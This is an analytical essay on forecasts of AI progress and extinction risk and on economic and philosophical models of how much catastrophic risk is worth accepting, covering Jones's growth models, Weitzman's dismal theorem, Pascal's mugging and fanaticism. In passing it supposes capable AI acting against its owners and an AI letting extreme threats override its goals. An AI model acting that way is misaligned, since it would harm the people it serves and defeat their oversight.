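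Public warnings are even more selective than surveys, because people with unremarkable estimates rarely make headlines. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* reported the view of a departing Anthropic safety researcher about the next ten years. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, quoted Paul Christiano, who now saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Christiano had earlier stressed how much people could learn from experiments on weaker systems, so his warning, though still one person's judgement, is more informative than one from someone who had always expected disaster.

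### What the question says

Wording can change an answer as much as the choice of respondents. Respondents surveyed by Grace and colleagues gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but they didn't give the same chance for every occupation until 2116. Since occupations consist of tasks, the gap of almost 70 years is hard to justify. In a study of college graduates, estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly a factor of a million depending on how researchers asked. People gave far lower estimates after seeing the odds of some other rare events.

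Readers can also mistake a survey's question for a different one. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys the same experts repeatedly. The institute first reported that the experts gave rapid progress by 2030 a 23% chance. A discussion of *Introducing LEAP* pointed out that the survey had actually asked what share of the panel would eventually say that the rapid scenario fitted best. An expert could expect 23% of colleagues to say so and still be almost certain that those colleagues would be wrong. The institute corrected its report.

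The word "catastrophe" creates a similar problem. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of catastrophic results within five years. But a catastrophe could mean a million deaths or a financial loss of $100 billion. Humanity could recover from either, so these figures are not comparable to estimates of extinction risk.

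O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, object to the Grace survey's whole approach. They argue that asking researchers for the probability of extinction treats them as if they had special knowledge of the future, and leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk. They also note that the organisation behind the survey focuses on existential risk. Their own mid-2024 survey asked 4,260 researchers what one thing about AI worried them most. Only 3% named existential risk, against 11% for malicious use and 9% for misinformation. About 87% thought the benefits of AI at least balanced the risks.

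This corrects the impression that most AI researchers spend their time worrying about extinction, but it doesn't contradict the 5% median. Someone can give extinction a 5% chance and worry more about misinformation, which is already here. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the leader of the Grace survey replied to critics that four different wordings had produced similar answers. That makes one badly worded question a less likely cause of the result. But all four questions asked for a number, and the similar answers don't show that respondents had a sound basis for giving one.

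### Forecasts and events up to December 2026

Some of these forecasts are now old enough to check. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares predictions of AI progress with what happened over 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

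The largest surprise was in mathematics. In the 2024 survey of AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. AI solved one of those problems in September 2026. In November a mathematician at Anthropic released a proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's AI. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof that month in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, had forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. AI had reached 94% by September.

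The economy has changed much less. In "The AI Boom's Two Engines" (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman estimated that building data centres had raised US output by about 0.3%, or 0.6% together with the stock market boom. He called the signs of higher productivity "debatable and not large". The effect on jobs has also been small, except perhaps for young workers. In *No Widespread Displacement* (August 2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. But Karger and colleagues cite a Danish study that found a similar decline and no strong link between it and firms' adoption of AI.

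### What each side can infer

People who expect fast progress can fairly say that most forecasters underestimated AI, and that surveys completed before the results in mathematics probably give rapid progress too low a chance. If those results were three times as likely in a world on course for rapid progress as in any other, the economists' estimate of 14% would rise to about 33%.

The factor of three is a guess, and it should stay small because proofs are much easier to check than most other work. Klainerman (2026) also points out in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* that such results do not by themselves demonstrate a self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence. Even if that acceleration occurred, we would not know from it whether people could control the systems it produced.

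Narayanan and Kapoor predicted the gap between AI's abilities and its economic effects, but so did many of their opponents. Todd, for example, expected most of the economy to "continue pretty much as normal for a while". If small effects by 2026 were 90% likely on the normal-technology view and 80% likely on the opposing view, seeing them should raise an evenly divided person's confidence in the normal-technology view from 50% to only 53%. Large effects on growth would have been much more informative, because few people on either side expected them so soon.

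Accuracy on short-term forecasts also doesn't settle the probability of extinction. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked 38 predictions from the 2022 tournament that had resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall, so their records give no reason to prefer the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% to the AI experts' estimate of 3%.

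People who forecast AI's abilities well may not forecast its consequences as well. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, an earlier scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo. The scenario's technical predictions mostly held up, but its political and cultural ones mostly did not. Whether AI leads to abundance or disaster will depend partly on governments and companies, so a forecaster's good record on technical progress is only a limited reason to trust their predictions of either outcome.

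### Why the two tails rise together

The abilities that would make AI most useful would also make it most dangerous. A system that can design new treatments without help may also be able to design new diseases. If AI did a century of research in a decade, as Amodei expects, nobody could check all the work. An AI that can run a company or a laboratory alone has more opportunity to act against its owners than one that only answers questions.

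The clearest survey evidence comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a LEAP survey from May and June 2026. The experts surveyed estimated the chance that AI would cause the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period. The table gives their median estimates.

| Catastrophe by | If AI progress to 2030 is slow | If it is rapid |
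|---|---:|---:|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

We can combine these figures with the economists' forecast, although different people made them. If rapid progress has a 14% chance, and moderate progress is no more dangerous than slow progress, the risk by 2100 is

0.14 × 10% + 0.86 × 2% = 3.1%.

The rapid case accounts for nearly half of this risk despite its low probability. If that probability rose to 33%, the total risk would be 4.6%. Great benefits would also become more likely, because in the rapid case AI could compress years of medical research into months.

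Let *r* be the probability that very powerful AI arrives, *g* the chance that it then leads to an extremely good outcome, and *b* the chance that it then leads to an extremely bad one. If neither extreme can happen without such AI, their probabilities are *rg* and *rb*. With *r* at 14%, *g* at 30% and *b* at 10%, the good extreme has a probability of 4.2% and the bad one 1.4%. Raising *r* to 33% more than doubles both, to 9.9% and 3.3%, but the good extreme is still three times as likely as the bad one.

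Evidence that powerful AI is coming raises the probability of both the best and the worst outcomes. Their probabilities are therefore correlated, even though the two outcomes can't both happen. But such evidence leaves the ratio of the probabilities unchanged, so it doesn't help a planner choose between preparing for the best case and preparing for the worst. That choice requires evidence about how likely each outcome is if powerful AI is built, such as whether developers can control their most capable systems.

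The correlation is not perfect, because weaker AI can still do great harm. Even in a scenario of slow progress, the LEAP experts attributed roughly 30% of the risk of a global catastrophe this century to AI and expected US losses from cybercrime to more than double between 2025 and 2031. Some benefits might also come from specialised medical tools that pose little danger of a takeover.

The speed of progress may also change *b*. Optimistic and pessimistic forecasters agreed in their written explanations that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. A system that arrives in 2045 could offer the same cures as one that arrives in 2028 with less risk of catastrophe, but many people who needed those cures would have died in the meantime.

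## How fast extra wealth and extra years lose value

Even if we knew how likely the best and worst outcomes were, we would still need to know how much better the best ones are than the lives people already have. Each extra unit of consumption adds less to a person's welfare than the one before, so an income a thousand times larger would not make anyone's life a thousand times better. Economists call this diminishing marginal utility. How quickly marginal utility diminishes largely determines how much risk is worth taking for a much richer world.

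### A value scale with a ceiling

Economists usually describe the welfare, or utility, that a person gets from consumption *c* with the function

*u*(*c*) = *ū* + *c*^(1−γ)/(1−γ).

γ (gamma) measures how quickly extra consumption loses value. When γ is 1, the function becomes *ū* + ln *c*, or log utility. Death counts as zero, and the constant *ū* makes life better than death.

If γ is above 1, the second term is negative and shrinks towards zero as consumption grows, so utility always stays below *ū*. Economists call this bounded utility. If γ is 1 or less, utility has no upper limit, although log utility grows very slowly.

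The economist Charles Jones used this function to study how much risk of extinction is worth accepting for faster growth. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, which a journal published as *The AI Dilemma* (2024), sets *ū* from the value people place on their own lives. Americans' choices typically imply a value of about $10 million for the life of a 40-year-old with 40 years left. That is $250,000 a year, or about six times average consumption of $40,000. In the model, the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, is

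*v* = *u*(*c*)/(*c* × *u*′(*c*)) = *ūc*^(γ−1) + 1/(1−γ).

If today's consumption is 1, γ is 2 and *ū* is 7, then *v* is 6 and utility is 7 − 1/*c*. Utility is 6 today, rises to 6.5 if consumption doubles, and approaches 7 as consumption grows without limit. Unlimited wealth would therefore make life only a sixth better, or a twelfth better if γ is 3 and *v* is still 6.

### How long to run a dangerous AI

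In Jones's simplest model, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a constant yearly risk of killing everyone. A planner decides how many years to run the AI, and consumption then stays at the level it has reached.

Suppose running the AI carries a 1% risk each year of losing all later years. Running it for another year also adds about 10% to consumption in every later year. If a year of life is worth *v* years' consumption, and *v* is now six, the risk is equivalent to losing about 6% of consumption in those years. The gain is larger, so the planner should start. But *v* rises as people grow richer, and the planner should stop when it reaches 10%/1% = 10.

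With log utility, *v* is 6 + ln *c*, which reaches 10 when consumption has grown by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. This takes 40 years, and the chance of surviving them is e^(−0.4), or 67%, so the planner accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction. With γ at 2, *v* is 7*c* − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption has risen by only 57%. The planner then stops after four and a half years, at a total extinction risk of 4%.

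If the risk is 2% a year instead, the expected loss from another year of AI is 12% and the gain is still only 10%, so the planner never starts, whatever the value of γ. The threshold is 1.67% a year. With log utility, the choice is very sensitive to risk near this threshold. At 1.5% a year, the planner would run the AI for less than seven years instead of 40. Jones says he made up the two risk figures, so the model shows how the trade-off works but can't be used to decide whether to go ahead.

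### The cutoff for a single gamble

In Jones's richer model, the planner either adopts AI permanently or never does, and adoption carries a one-time risk *x* of immediate extinction. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year. The planner discounts future welfare at an effective rate *r* of 2%. Half of that rate comes from a 1% yearly risk of death, and the other half is impatience minus an allowance for births.

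With γ at 2, utility each year is the ceiling of 7 minus a shortfall of 1/*c*. A constant 7 a year, discounted at *r*, is worth 7/*r*. The shortfall shrinks as consumption grows at rate *g*, so its discounted total is 1/(*r* + *g*). The value of the future is therefore

*W* = 7/*r* − 1/(*r* + *g*).

Without AI this is 350 − 25 = 325. If AI brought a singularity with infinite consumption at once, the shortfall would vanish and the future would be worth 350. Adoption is then worthwhile if

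(1 − *x*) × 350 > 325, or *x* < 7.1%.

The general formula for this cutoff is

1/(1 + (γ−1)*v*) × 1/(1 + (γ−1)*g*/*r*) = 1/7 × 1/2.

The one seventh is the gap between today's utility and the ceiling, as a share of the ceiling. The factor of one half appears because, after discounting, ordinary growth would close half of that gap anyway. If AI brought 10% growth instead of infinite consumption, the future would be worth 341.7 and the cutoff would be 4.9%.

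The table gives Jones's cutoffs, including the cases where AI also halves the yearly risk of death.

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, mortality halved | Infinite consumption, mortality halved |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

If γ is 1 or less, infinite consumption is worth any risk of extinction short of certainty. Jones finds this unappealing, and most economists use a γ above 1.

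If wealth is the only benefit counted and γ is 2, the cutoffs are close to many experts' estimates of the risk. A planner who expects 10% growth would be almost indifferent about adoption at the AI researchers' 2023 median estimate of 5%, but would reject it at their mean estimate of 16%, even if it made consumption infinite.

### Why longer life changes the answer

Halving mortality in this model doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years and lowers *r* from 2% to 1.5%. With 10% growth, the future is then worth 7/0.015 − 1/0.115 = 458, and the cutoff rises from 4.9% to 29%. Longer life accounts for nearly all of this increase. If AI halved mortality but left growth at 2%, the cutoff would still be 26%.

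Extra wealth can only raise each year's utility towards the ceiling, but each extra year of life adds a full year at the utility people already enjoy. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, gives the example that we do not need a fourth flat-screen television, but we do need more years to enjoy what we have. Jones also describes lower mortality and extinction risk as "in the same units". A person who would otherwise die of cancer loses no more by dying from AI at the same age.

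The case for planning around the best outcomes is therefore much stronger when it depends on medicine rather than money. Doubt about the medical gains weakens this case, as it does in Bostrom's go/no-go test. If a successful launch had only an even chance of halving mortality, the 29% cutoff would fall to 19%.

### Patience can lower the cutoff or raise it

In Jones's model, if AI brings only wealth, a planner who cares more about the distant future accepts less extinction risk. Lowering *r* from 2% to 0.55% cuts the cutoff for infinite consumption from 7.1% to 3.1%, and the cutoff approaches zero as *r* does. Ordinary growth would eventually bring people close to the ceiling without AI, so the wealth from AI only gets them there sooner, while extinction is a permanent loss.

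If AI also halves mortality, the same change in patience raises the cutoff from 30% to 91%. The effective discount rate is then 0.55% without AI and 0.05% with it, so a steady stream of welfare is worth eleven times as much with AI. Part of this difference comes from assuming a constant birth rate, which makes the population grow faster forever once fewer people die. Jones therefore adds a simpler example in which the same number of people are born each year, AI doubles their lifespans, and the planner does not discount. Total welfare doubles, so the planner accepts a risk of up to 50%.

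Both results assume that people would never get the longer lives without AI. If medicine would double lifespans a century later anyway, longer life would be a head start too, and the cutoff for a planner who does not discount would fall to zero. Such a planner has reason to gamble only for a gain that lasts and that can't be reached by a safer route.

Patience also raises the tolerable risk if utility has no ceiling, because a faster-growing economy then keeps pulling further ahead. In calculations by Growiec and Prettner with log utility and 30% growth, lowering the discount rate from 5% to 0.2% raises the tolerable risk from 34% to 88%.

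Bostrom finds another reversal in how discounting affects the best launch date. If AI only lengthens life, discounting favours launching later, because the extra years are far away. But if AI also makes life much better, discounting can favour launching earlier, because impatient people want the better life soon.

### Whether extra years lose value too

Few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately. Bostrom takes this as a sign that people value later years less than earlier ones. He therefore models the value of *x* years of life as proportional to *x*^(1−γ), with γ = 0.26, a typical figure from health economics. This γ can differ from the one for consumption.

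A life 35 times as long is then worth 35^0.74, or about 14, times as much. The table applies this to his go/no-go test, where success gives 1,400 years of life and the alternative is 40. It also includes the 3% yearly discount rate from his later models.

| Value of extra years | No discounting | 3% discount rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Every year counts equally | 97% | 44% |
| Later years count less (γ = 0.26) | 93% | 35% |

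Discounting matters far more than the diminishing value of years. At a 3% discount rate, the 1,400 years are worth about 33 undiscounted years, and the 40 years about 18. In Bostrom's timing models, diminishing value moves the best launch date somewhat later but doesn't change the overall pattern.

A γ of 0.26 is probably too low for gambles of this kind. It implies that people should accept up to a 40% chance of immediate death to double their remaining years, and many would refuse. It also puts no upper limit on the value of a long life. If 1,400 years were worth only twice as much as 40, the undiscounted cutoff would be 50%. Some people think that years beyond about seventy add little. Bostrom replies that they may be picturing the frailty of old age, which superintelligence might remove. His reply is fair, but it is untested because nobody has lived long enough.

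### A much stricter planner

Growiec and Prettner find far lower cutoffs than Jones. In their baseline, where γ is 1.5, the discount rate is 3% and AI raises annual growth from 1.75% to 30%, the planner should go ahead only if the risk of immediate extinction is below 0.28%. Raising γ to 2 lowers the cutoff to about one in 87,000, while log utility (γ = 1) raises it to 45%.

The difference from Jones comes mainly from the value of life. Growiec and Prettner set utility to zero at the consumption a person needs to survive, instead of fitting their function to what people will pay to avoid danger. Their results imply that consumption today is about 47,000 times that level. With γ at 1.5, this makes a year of life worth over 400 years of consumption. Using Jones's figure of six years and keeping everything else the same raises the cutoff from 0.28% to about 16%. Jones's figure has better evidence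 behind it, so 0.28% is not a good estimate of the risk worth taking.

The baseline planner would also accept an AI certain to kill everyone, as long as it did so at least 196 years after taking control. This is almost the same result, since at a 3% discount rate everything that happens after 196 years carries only about 0.28% of the total weight. Anyone who thinks that deaths two centuries from now matter as much as deaths today should reject the discount rate and therefore the cutoff.

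Their other question is what the planner would pay for safety if AI were coming anyway. Even with log utility, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. To see why, note that utility in the good future averages about 20.8 a year after discounting, so a 10% chance of losing it costs 2.08 a year. Cutting consumption permanently to a share *s* of its former level costs −ln *s* a year. The two are equal when

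*s* = e^(−2.08) = 0.125.

This loss is large, but an economy growing by 30% a year would make it up in about seven years. The result is also much less sensitive to the value of life than the cutoffs are. With Jones's figure of six, the planner would still give up 80%. To avoid a 1% chance of immediate extinction and a further 1% chance of extinction fifty years later, Growiec and Prettner's planner would give up about 25%.

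These figures measure the value of safety but not its cost. If more spending would reduce the risk, they support Growiec and Prettner's conclusion that the world spends far too little on AI safety.

### Whether extinction is just the sum of individual deaths

In Jones's models, a 10% chance that everyone dies is exactly as bad as the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person faces the same chance of dying. He acknowledges that many people think extinction is worse and that their view would lower the cutoffs.

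*The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) explains one reason for the difference. Let *m* be a person's yearly risk of dying from ordinary causes and *M* the yearly risk of extinction. A purely selfish person discounts the future at about *m* + *M* and has no reason to distinguish between the two risks. Someone who cares equally about all their descendants discounts at about *m* + *M* − *b*, where *b* is the birth rate. If births replace ordinary deaths, *b* cancels *m* and only *M* remains, since children can carry on a family after one of its members dies but not after extinction.

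Jones's reversal also depends on births. His planner adds up the welfare of everyone alive at each date, so halving mortality helps largely because it leaves more people alive. If births fell just enough to keep the population on its old path, total welfare would be no higher than with faster growth alone, and the 29% cutoff would drop back to 4.9%. A planner who cares about the longer lives themselves, as Bostrom does in his 2026 paper, would not accept this result. But someone who wants AI for longevity then has to defend the value of long lives directly rather than rely on total welfare.

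Valuing humanity's survival for its own sake lowers Jones's cutoffs, as it does Bostrom's. If survival counts for as much as all the welfare in the future without AI (325 in the example above), the cutoff with γ at 2 and 10% growth falls from 4.9% to 2.5%. If AI also halves mortality, the same change lowers the cutoff from 29% to 17%.

People who learn that extinction is more likely than they thought may invest less in preventing it, because a less certain future gives them reason to be less patient. This effect gives *The Paradox of Doom* its title, and Thorstad's constant-risk result has a similar cause.

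### Whether everyday choices reveal the right γ

Economists estimate γ from ordinary behaviour, such as how people save, work and respond to risk. Most of the estimates Growiec and Prettner rely on are above 1, which favours a ceiling. But the same number has to describe both how evenly people like to spread their spending over time and how much extinction risk humanity should bear. Growiec and Prettner admit that nobody knows how closely these are related.

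The estimates also come from fairly small changes in consumption, whereas Jones's log-utility planner expects a 55-fold increase. For comparison, US output per person has grown about 18-fold since 1870. Two utility functions that fit today's choices almost equally well can differ enormously at 55 times today's consumption.

The ceiling could also move. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) objects that consumption, total utility and survival leave out much of what would make life good after AGI. Friendship, freedom and a sense of purpose could change even if consumption doesn't. We can represent such changes in Jones's model by changing *ū*. With γ at 2, 10% growth and unchanged mortality, raising *ū* from 7 to 8 lifts the cutoff from 4.9% to 17%. Lowering it to 6.5 makes AI not worth developing even with no risk of extinction. A modest change in these other parts of life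 could therefore matter more than any amount of extra wealth.

### Who takes the gamble

All these cutoffs are for a planner who weighs everyone's welfare, but no such planner exists. Jones points out that AI companies do not account for all the risks they impose on others. Growiec and Prettner expect a few political leaders and heads of AI companies to make the decision. They think these people's careers suggest an unusually low fear of risk, and that competition may make them feel they have no choice. If AI offered 10% growth, no medical gains and a 20% risk of extinction, a leader with nearly log utility would go ahead, while a public with γ at 2 would want to refuse.

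Wealth by itself should make people more cautious. With γ at 2, the highest risk worth taking for infinite consumption is 14% for someone who consumes half the average, 7.1% for someone at the average and 0.7% for someone who consumes ten times the average. Rich people who still favour the gamble must have a lower γ, feel pressure from rivals, or want something other than consumption, such as longer life, power or a place in history.

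Poorer people have more to gain, but only if the wealth reaches them. If AI would not make their incomes grow faster or their lives longer, their cutoff is zero.

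## Whether small probabilities of enormous stakes should decide

Jones could weigh wealth against extinction because his model gives survival a finite value and the risks he considers are a few percent. Other arguments about the future rely on outcomes that are far less likely but have far larger stakes. If a planner multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and adds the results, one such outcome can outweigh everything else, including outcomes that are almost certain.

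### Fat tails

Suppose a disaster that kills a thousand people has a 10% chance of happening each year, and each tenfold increase in deaths makes a disaster five times less likely.

| Deaths | Yearly chance | Expected deaths a year |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | 10% | 100 |
| 10,000 | 2% | 200 |
| 100,000 | 0.4% | 400 |
| 1 million | 0.08% | 800 |
| 10 million | 0.016% | 1,600 |
| 100 million | 0.0032% | 3,200 |
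| 1 billion | 0.00064% | 6,400 |

The largest disaster occurs about once in 156,000 years, yet it accounts for half of all expected deaths. Disasters that kill a million people or more account for 94% of expected deaths, but about nine in ten centuries would have none. The average loss over the past century would therefore usually be a small fraction of the true long-run average.

If each tenfold increase in deaths instead made a disaster 20 times less likely, expected deaths would halve at every step, and the largest disaster would contribute less than 1% of the total. Both tails are fat in the usual technical sense that probability falls more slowly than exponentially as outcomes become more extreme. So a fat tail dominates the expected loss only if severity grows faster than probability shrinks.

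### Weitzman's dismal theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman argued that the severity of outcomes can grow faster than their probability falls, so that the expected loss has no limit. *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman 2009) starts from a rough estimate that warming had a 5% chance of eventually exceeding 10°C and a 1% chance of exceeding 20°C. Weitzman called these figures unbelievably crude, and his theorem is about what follows when nobody can make them precise.

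Let consumption today be 1 and future consumption be e^*Y*, so that a large negative *Y* is a collapse. With the utility function that Jones used, but without his constant for the value of being alive, and with γ above 1, utility is proportional to

−e^(−(γ−1)*Y*).

It falls exponentially, without limit, as *Y* becomes more negative. If *Y* follows a bell curve with a known spread, the expected loss is still finite, because the tails of a bell curve shrink faster than any exponential.

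But if people have to estimate the spread from past observations, they must average over many bell curves, some much wider than others. The result is a different curve, called Student's *t*, with fatter tails. Under a bell curve, a result at least five spreads below the average has a probability of about one in 3.5 million. If ten observations are the only guide to the spread, it is about one in 3,700. Further out, the *t* curve falls only as a power of *Y*. An exponentially growing loss eventually grows faster than any power, so the expected loss is infinite. More observations make the tail thinner, but no finite number of them makes the expected loss finite.

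The same calculation gives an infinite expected gain if γ is below 1, since utility then grows exponentially with *Y*. With log utility, the expected value is finite. Whether the worst or the best outcomes dominate can therefore depend on whether γ is above or below 1.

Weitzman did not take the infinity literally. He assumed a minimum level of consumption below which people die, which he set from the value of survival. Let λ be this value, measured as a multiple of current consumption. With γ at 2, the share of consumption that people would give up to remove a probability *q* of extinction is

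*q*λ/(1 + *q*λ).

If *q* is 0.5%, this share is 83% when λ is 1,000 and 33% when λ is 100. When λ is 6, the figure Jones used for a year of life, the share is only 3%. Weitzman thought λ should be about 100 for one person's life and much higher for civilisation. The infinity is gone, but the answer now depends heavily on λ, which nobody knows well.

### Nordhaus's reply

*An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (Nordhaus 2009) accepts that the choice of distribution matters but argues that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. A later draft, *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus 2010), gives a simpler version, which shows that a fat tail is not enough by itself to make expected utility infinite. Suppose the probability density of very low consumption *c* is proportional to *c*^*k*, so that a smaller *k* means a fatter tail. Expected utility is then finite if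 *k* is greater than γ − 2, where γ is the coefficient of relative risk aversion. For example, it is finite when γ is 2.5 and *k* is 1.5, but infinite when γ is 3.5 and *k* is 1.

Nordhaus examined output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007 to see how fat the tail is in practice. Declines of more than half made up 1.1% of his observations. From the shape of this tail, he calculated that the theorem would apply only if γ were about 4 or more, which is higher than economists normally find. This is useful evidence about wars and depressions, but the rest of the world survived and could trade with each country in the sample and send it aid. A disaster that struck everyone at once might have a different tail.

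His objection to the utility function is more persuasive. If zero consumption is infinitely bad, humanity should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance that it will hit is one in 10^1,000,000, a conclusion nobody accepts. If extinction instead has a large but finite cost *L*, a chance of one in 10²⁰ adds only *L*/10²⁰ to the expected loss, and we can safely ignore it unless *L* is astronomical.

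In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, Weitzman (2009) replied that Nordhaus used the same kind of utility function in his own climate models. If the function fails in extreme cases, he argued, the results of those models also depend on assumptions that nobody has tested in such cases. This is a fair objection to confident forecasts that leave out the tail. But it doesn't show that the loss is unlimited, and without an unlimited loss the theorem no longer shows that catastrophe must dominate every other consideration.

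Nordhaus also described a test for whether a tail dominates a decision. Suppose a city plans for the worst earthquake in 100 years and bans buildings within 100 metres of a fault. It then repeats the analysis for the worst earthquake in 1,000 years, 10,000 years and so on. If the safe distance stops growing, the city has a usable answer. If it keeps growing to 200, 400 and 1,000 metres, the answer depends on where the analysis stops. He added that even an enormous tail is irrelevant to a policy that cannot change it.

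Weitzman mentioned AI in passing, listing "runaway computer systems" among half a dozen possible catastrophes. He thought none of them was nearly as critical as climate change, though he admitted this was little more than intuition. He worried less about asteroids because astronomers know a good deal about their orbits and past collisions. By that standard, AI should have worried him more, since nobody has observed a superintelligence.

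### Pascal's mugging

Assigning survival a finite value solves the problem only if the stakes have a limit. Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging* (2007) describes a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows stand for repeated exponentiation. Even 3↑↑↑3, with one arrow fewer, is a tower of exponents with over seven trillion threes in it.

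The threat is absurd, so its probability is extremely low. But common formal versions of Occam's razor give a hypothesis a lower probability the longer its shortest description is, and a few extra symbols can increase the number of victims far more than they reduce the probability. Yudkowsky feared that an AI built to reason this way would let such threats override all its other goals. He had no solution, though he said he would sooner doubt his grasp of rationality than pay.

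*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) is a dialogue that replaces the threat with a promise. A mugger asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet, which holds ten livres. Losing the money would be as bad for Pascal as losing one happy day. The mugger claims to have magical powers and offers 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life in return. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger will deliver at one in 10 quadrillion. The expected gain is 100 happy days against a loss of one, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

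We might reply that a bigger promise is less believable. Pascal makes this point early on, when the mugger promises him 20,000 livres that the mugger probably doesn't have. If the probability falls at least as fast as the promised reward grows, a larger promise never improves the bargain. That assumption is reasonable for money but harder to defend for magic. Someone who thinks the mugger might have unlimited powers has no obvious reason to find him ten times less believable whenever he promises ten times as much.

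Perhaps some unseen being is just as likely to reward people who refuse. The two possibilities would cancel only if their probabilities were exactly equal. As Yudkowsky noted, even a tiny difference between them would decide the matter.

Russell (2022), in *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, continues Bostrom's story with a friend who advises Pascal to allow for mistakes in his calculations. This is good advice because a mistake is far more likely than a one-in-10-quadrillion payoff. But Pascal would still need to know whether his calculations tend to come out too high or too low.

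### Fanaticism and the devil's trades

Philosophers use the term "fanaticism" for the view that any sure good, however large, is worth giving up for a chance, however tiny, of a large enough good. Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, applies the view to disasters as well, so a fanatic would make significant sacrifices to reduce the chance of an extreme catastrophe even slightly.

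*In defence of fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) defends the view with a choice between two uses for $2,000. One buys mosquito nets that will certainly save a life. The other pays for research into computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter that will be common in the far future. This research has a tiny chance of allowing infinitely many blissful lives. If we maximise expected value and put no limit on the value of additional lives, we should choose the research even when its chance of success is one in 10¹⁰⁰.

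Most people find it absurd to let tiny probabilities of enormous stakes decide. Wilkinson replies that our intuitions about small probabilities are poor. In one experiment, many people considered an operation with a 1% risk of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk, and in another, subjects would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of catastrophic loss. These mistakes show that people give too little weight to chances of 1%, but they are weak evidence about how well people judge chances of one in 10¹⁰⁰.

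The better argument for fanaticism is that avoiding it leads to other conclusions that are hard to accept. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine that you are on your deathbed with a ticket from God for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for one that gives ten years with probability 99.9%. Each further exchange multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999.

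| Trades accepted | Years of life if the ticket works | Chance that it works |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 100 | 10¹⁰⁰ | 90% |
| 1,000 | 10^1,000 | 37% |
| 10,000 | 10^10,000 | 1 in 22,000 |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | less than 1 in 10²¹ |

Every trade looks good, because it gives ten times as much life for a very slightly lower chance. But if you accept them all, you have exchanged a certain year for an almost certain death that night. Beckstead and Thomas prove that any theory for comparing gambles has at least one of three unattractive features:

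- Recklessness: it is right to accept a whole chain of this kind. This is nearly the same as fanaticism.
- Timidity: somewhere in the chain, no increase in the reward, however great, can make up for a tiny fall in its probability.
- Intransitivity: each ticket is better than the one before, but the last is not better than the first.

Intransitivity leaves people open to exploitation. Someone who would pay a little for each trade, and then pay to swap the last ticket for the first, could end up with the ticket they started with and less money, and could repeat the cycle. Beckstead and Thomas set intransitivity aside, so the main choice is between recklessness and timidity.

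### A ceiling on value

The most natural form of timidity is a bounded utility function, like the one in Jones's growth models. If nothing can be worth more than *B* lives, a gamble with a probability below 1/*B* is never better than saving one life for certain. A low bound makes us indifferent to large real differences, while a high one rules out only the most extreme gambles. If *B* is one trillion, for example, a one-in-a-billion chance could still be worth as much as 1,000 lives.

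Beckstead and Thomas argue that any such ceiling has strange effects. Suppose a machine has a 10% chance of working, and saves 1,000 lives if it does. An improved version works just as often, but saves 10,000 lives in 99% of the cases where it works and 999 in the rest. The next version saves 100,000 and 998 in those same cases, and each later version again multiplies the larger number by ten and lowers the smaller one by one. After 1,000 improvements, the machine has a 9.9% chance of saving 10^1,003 lives and otherwise saves nobody. Someone who believes in a ceiling must eventually reject one of these improvements, and so must hold that losing one more life in the unlikely case matters more than saving ten times as many people in a case that is 99 times as likely.

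A ceiling on value can also make a decision depend on events that we cannot affect. Suppose a distant galaxy may already contain an enormous flourishing population. One plan would create some new lives, but only if that galaxy is empty. Another would create a trillion times as many, with a trillion times the probability, but only if the galaxy is full. A timid planner may prefer the first plan because new lives add little to a universe already near the ceiling. Wilkinson similarly objects that the welfare of ancient Egyptians should surely have no bearing on which charity we support today.

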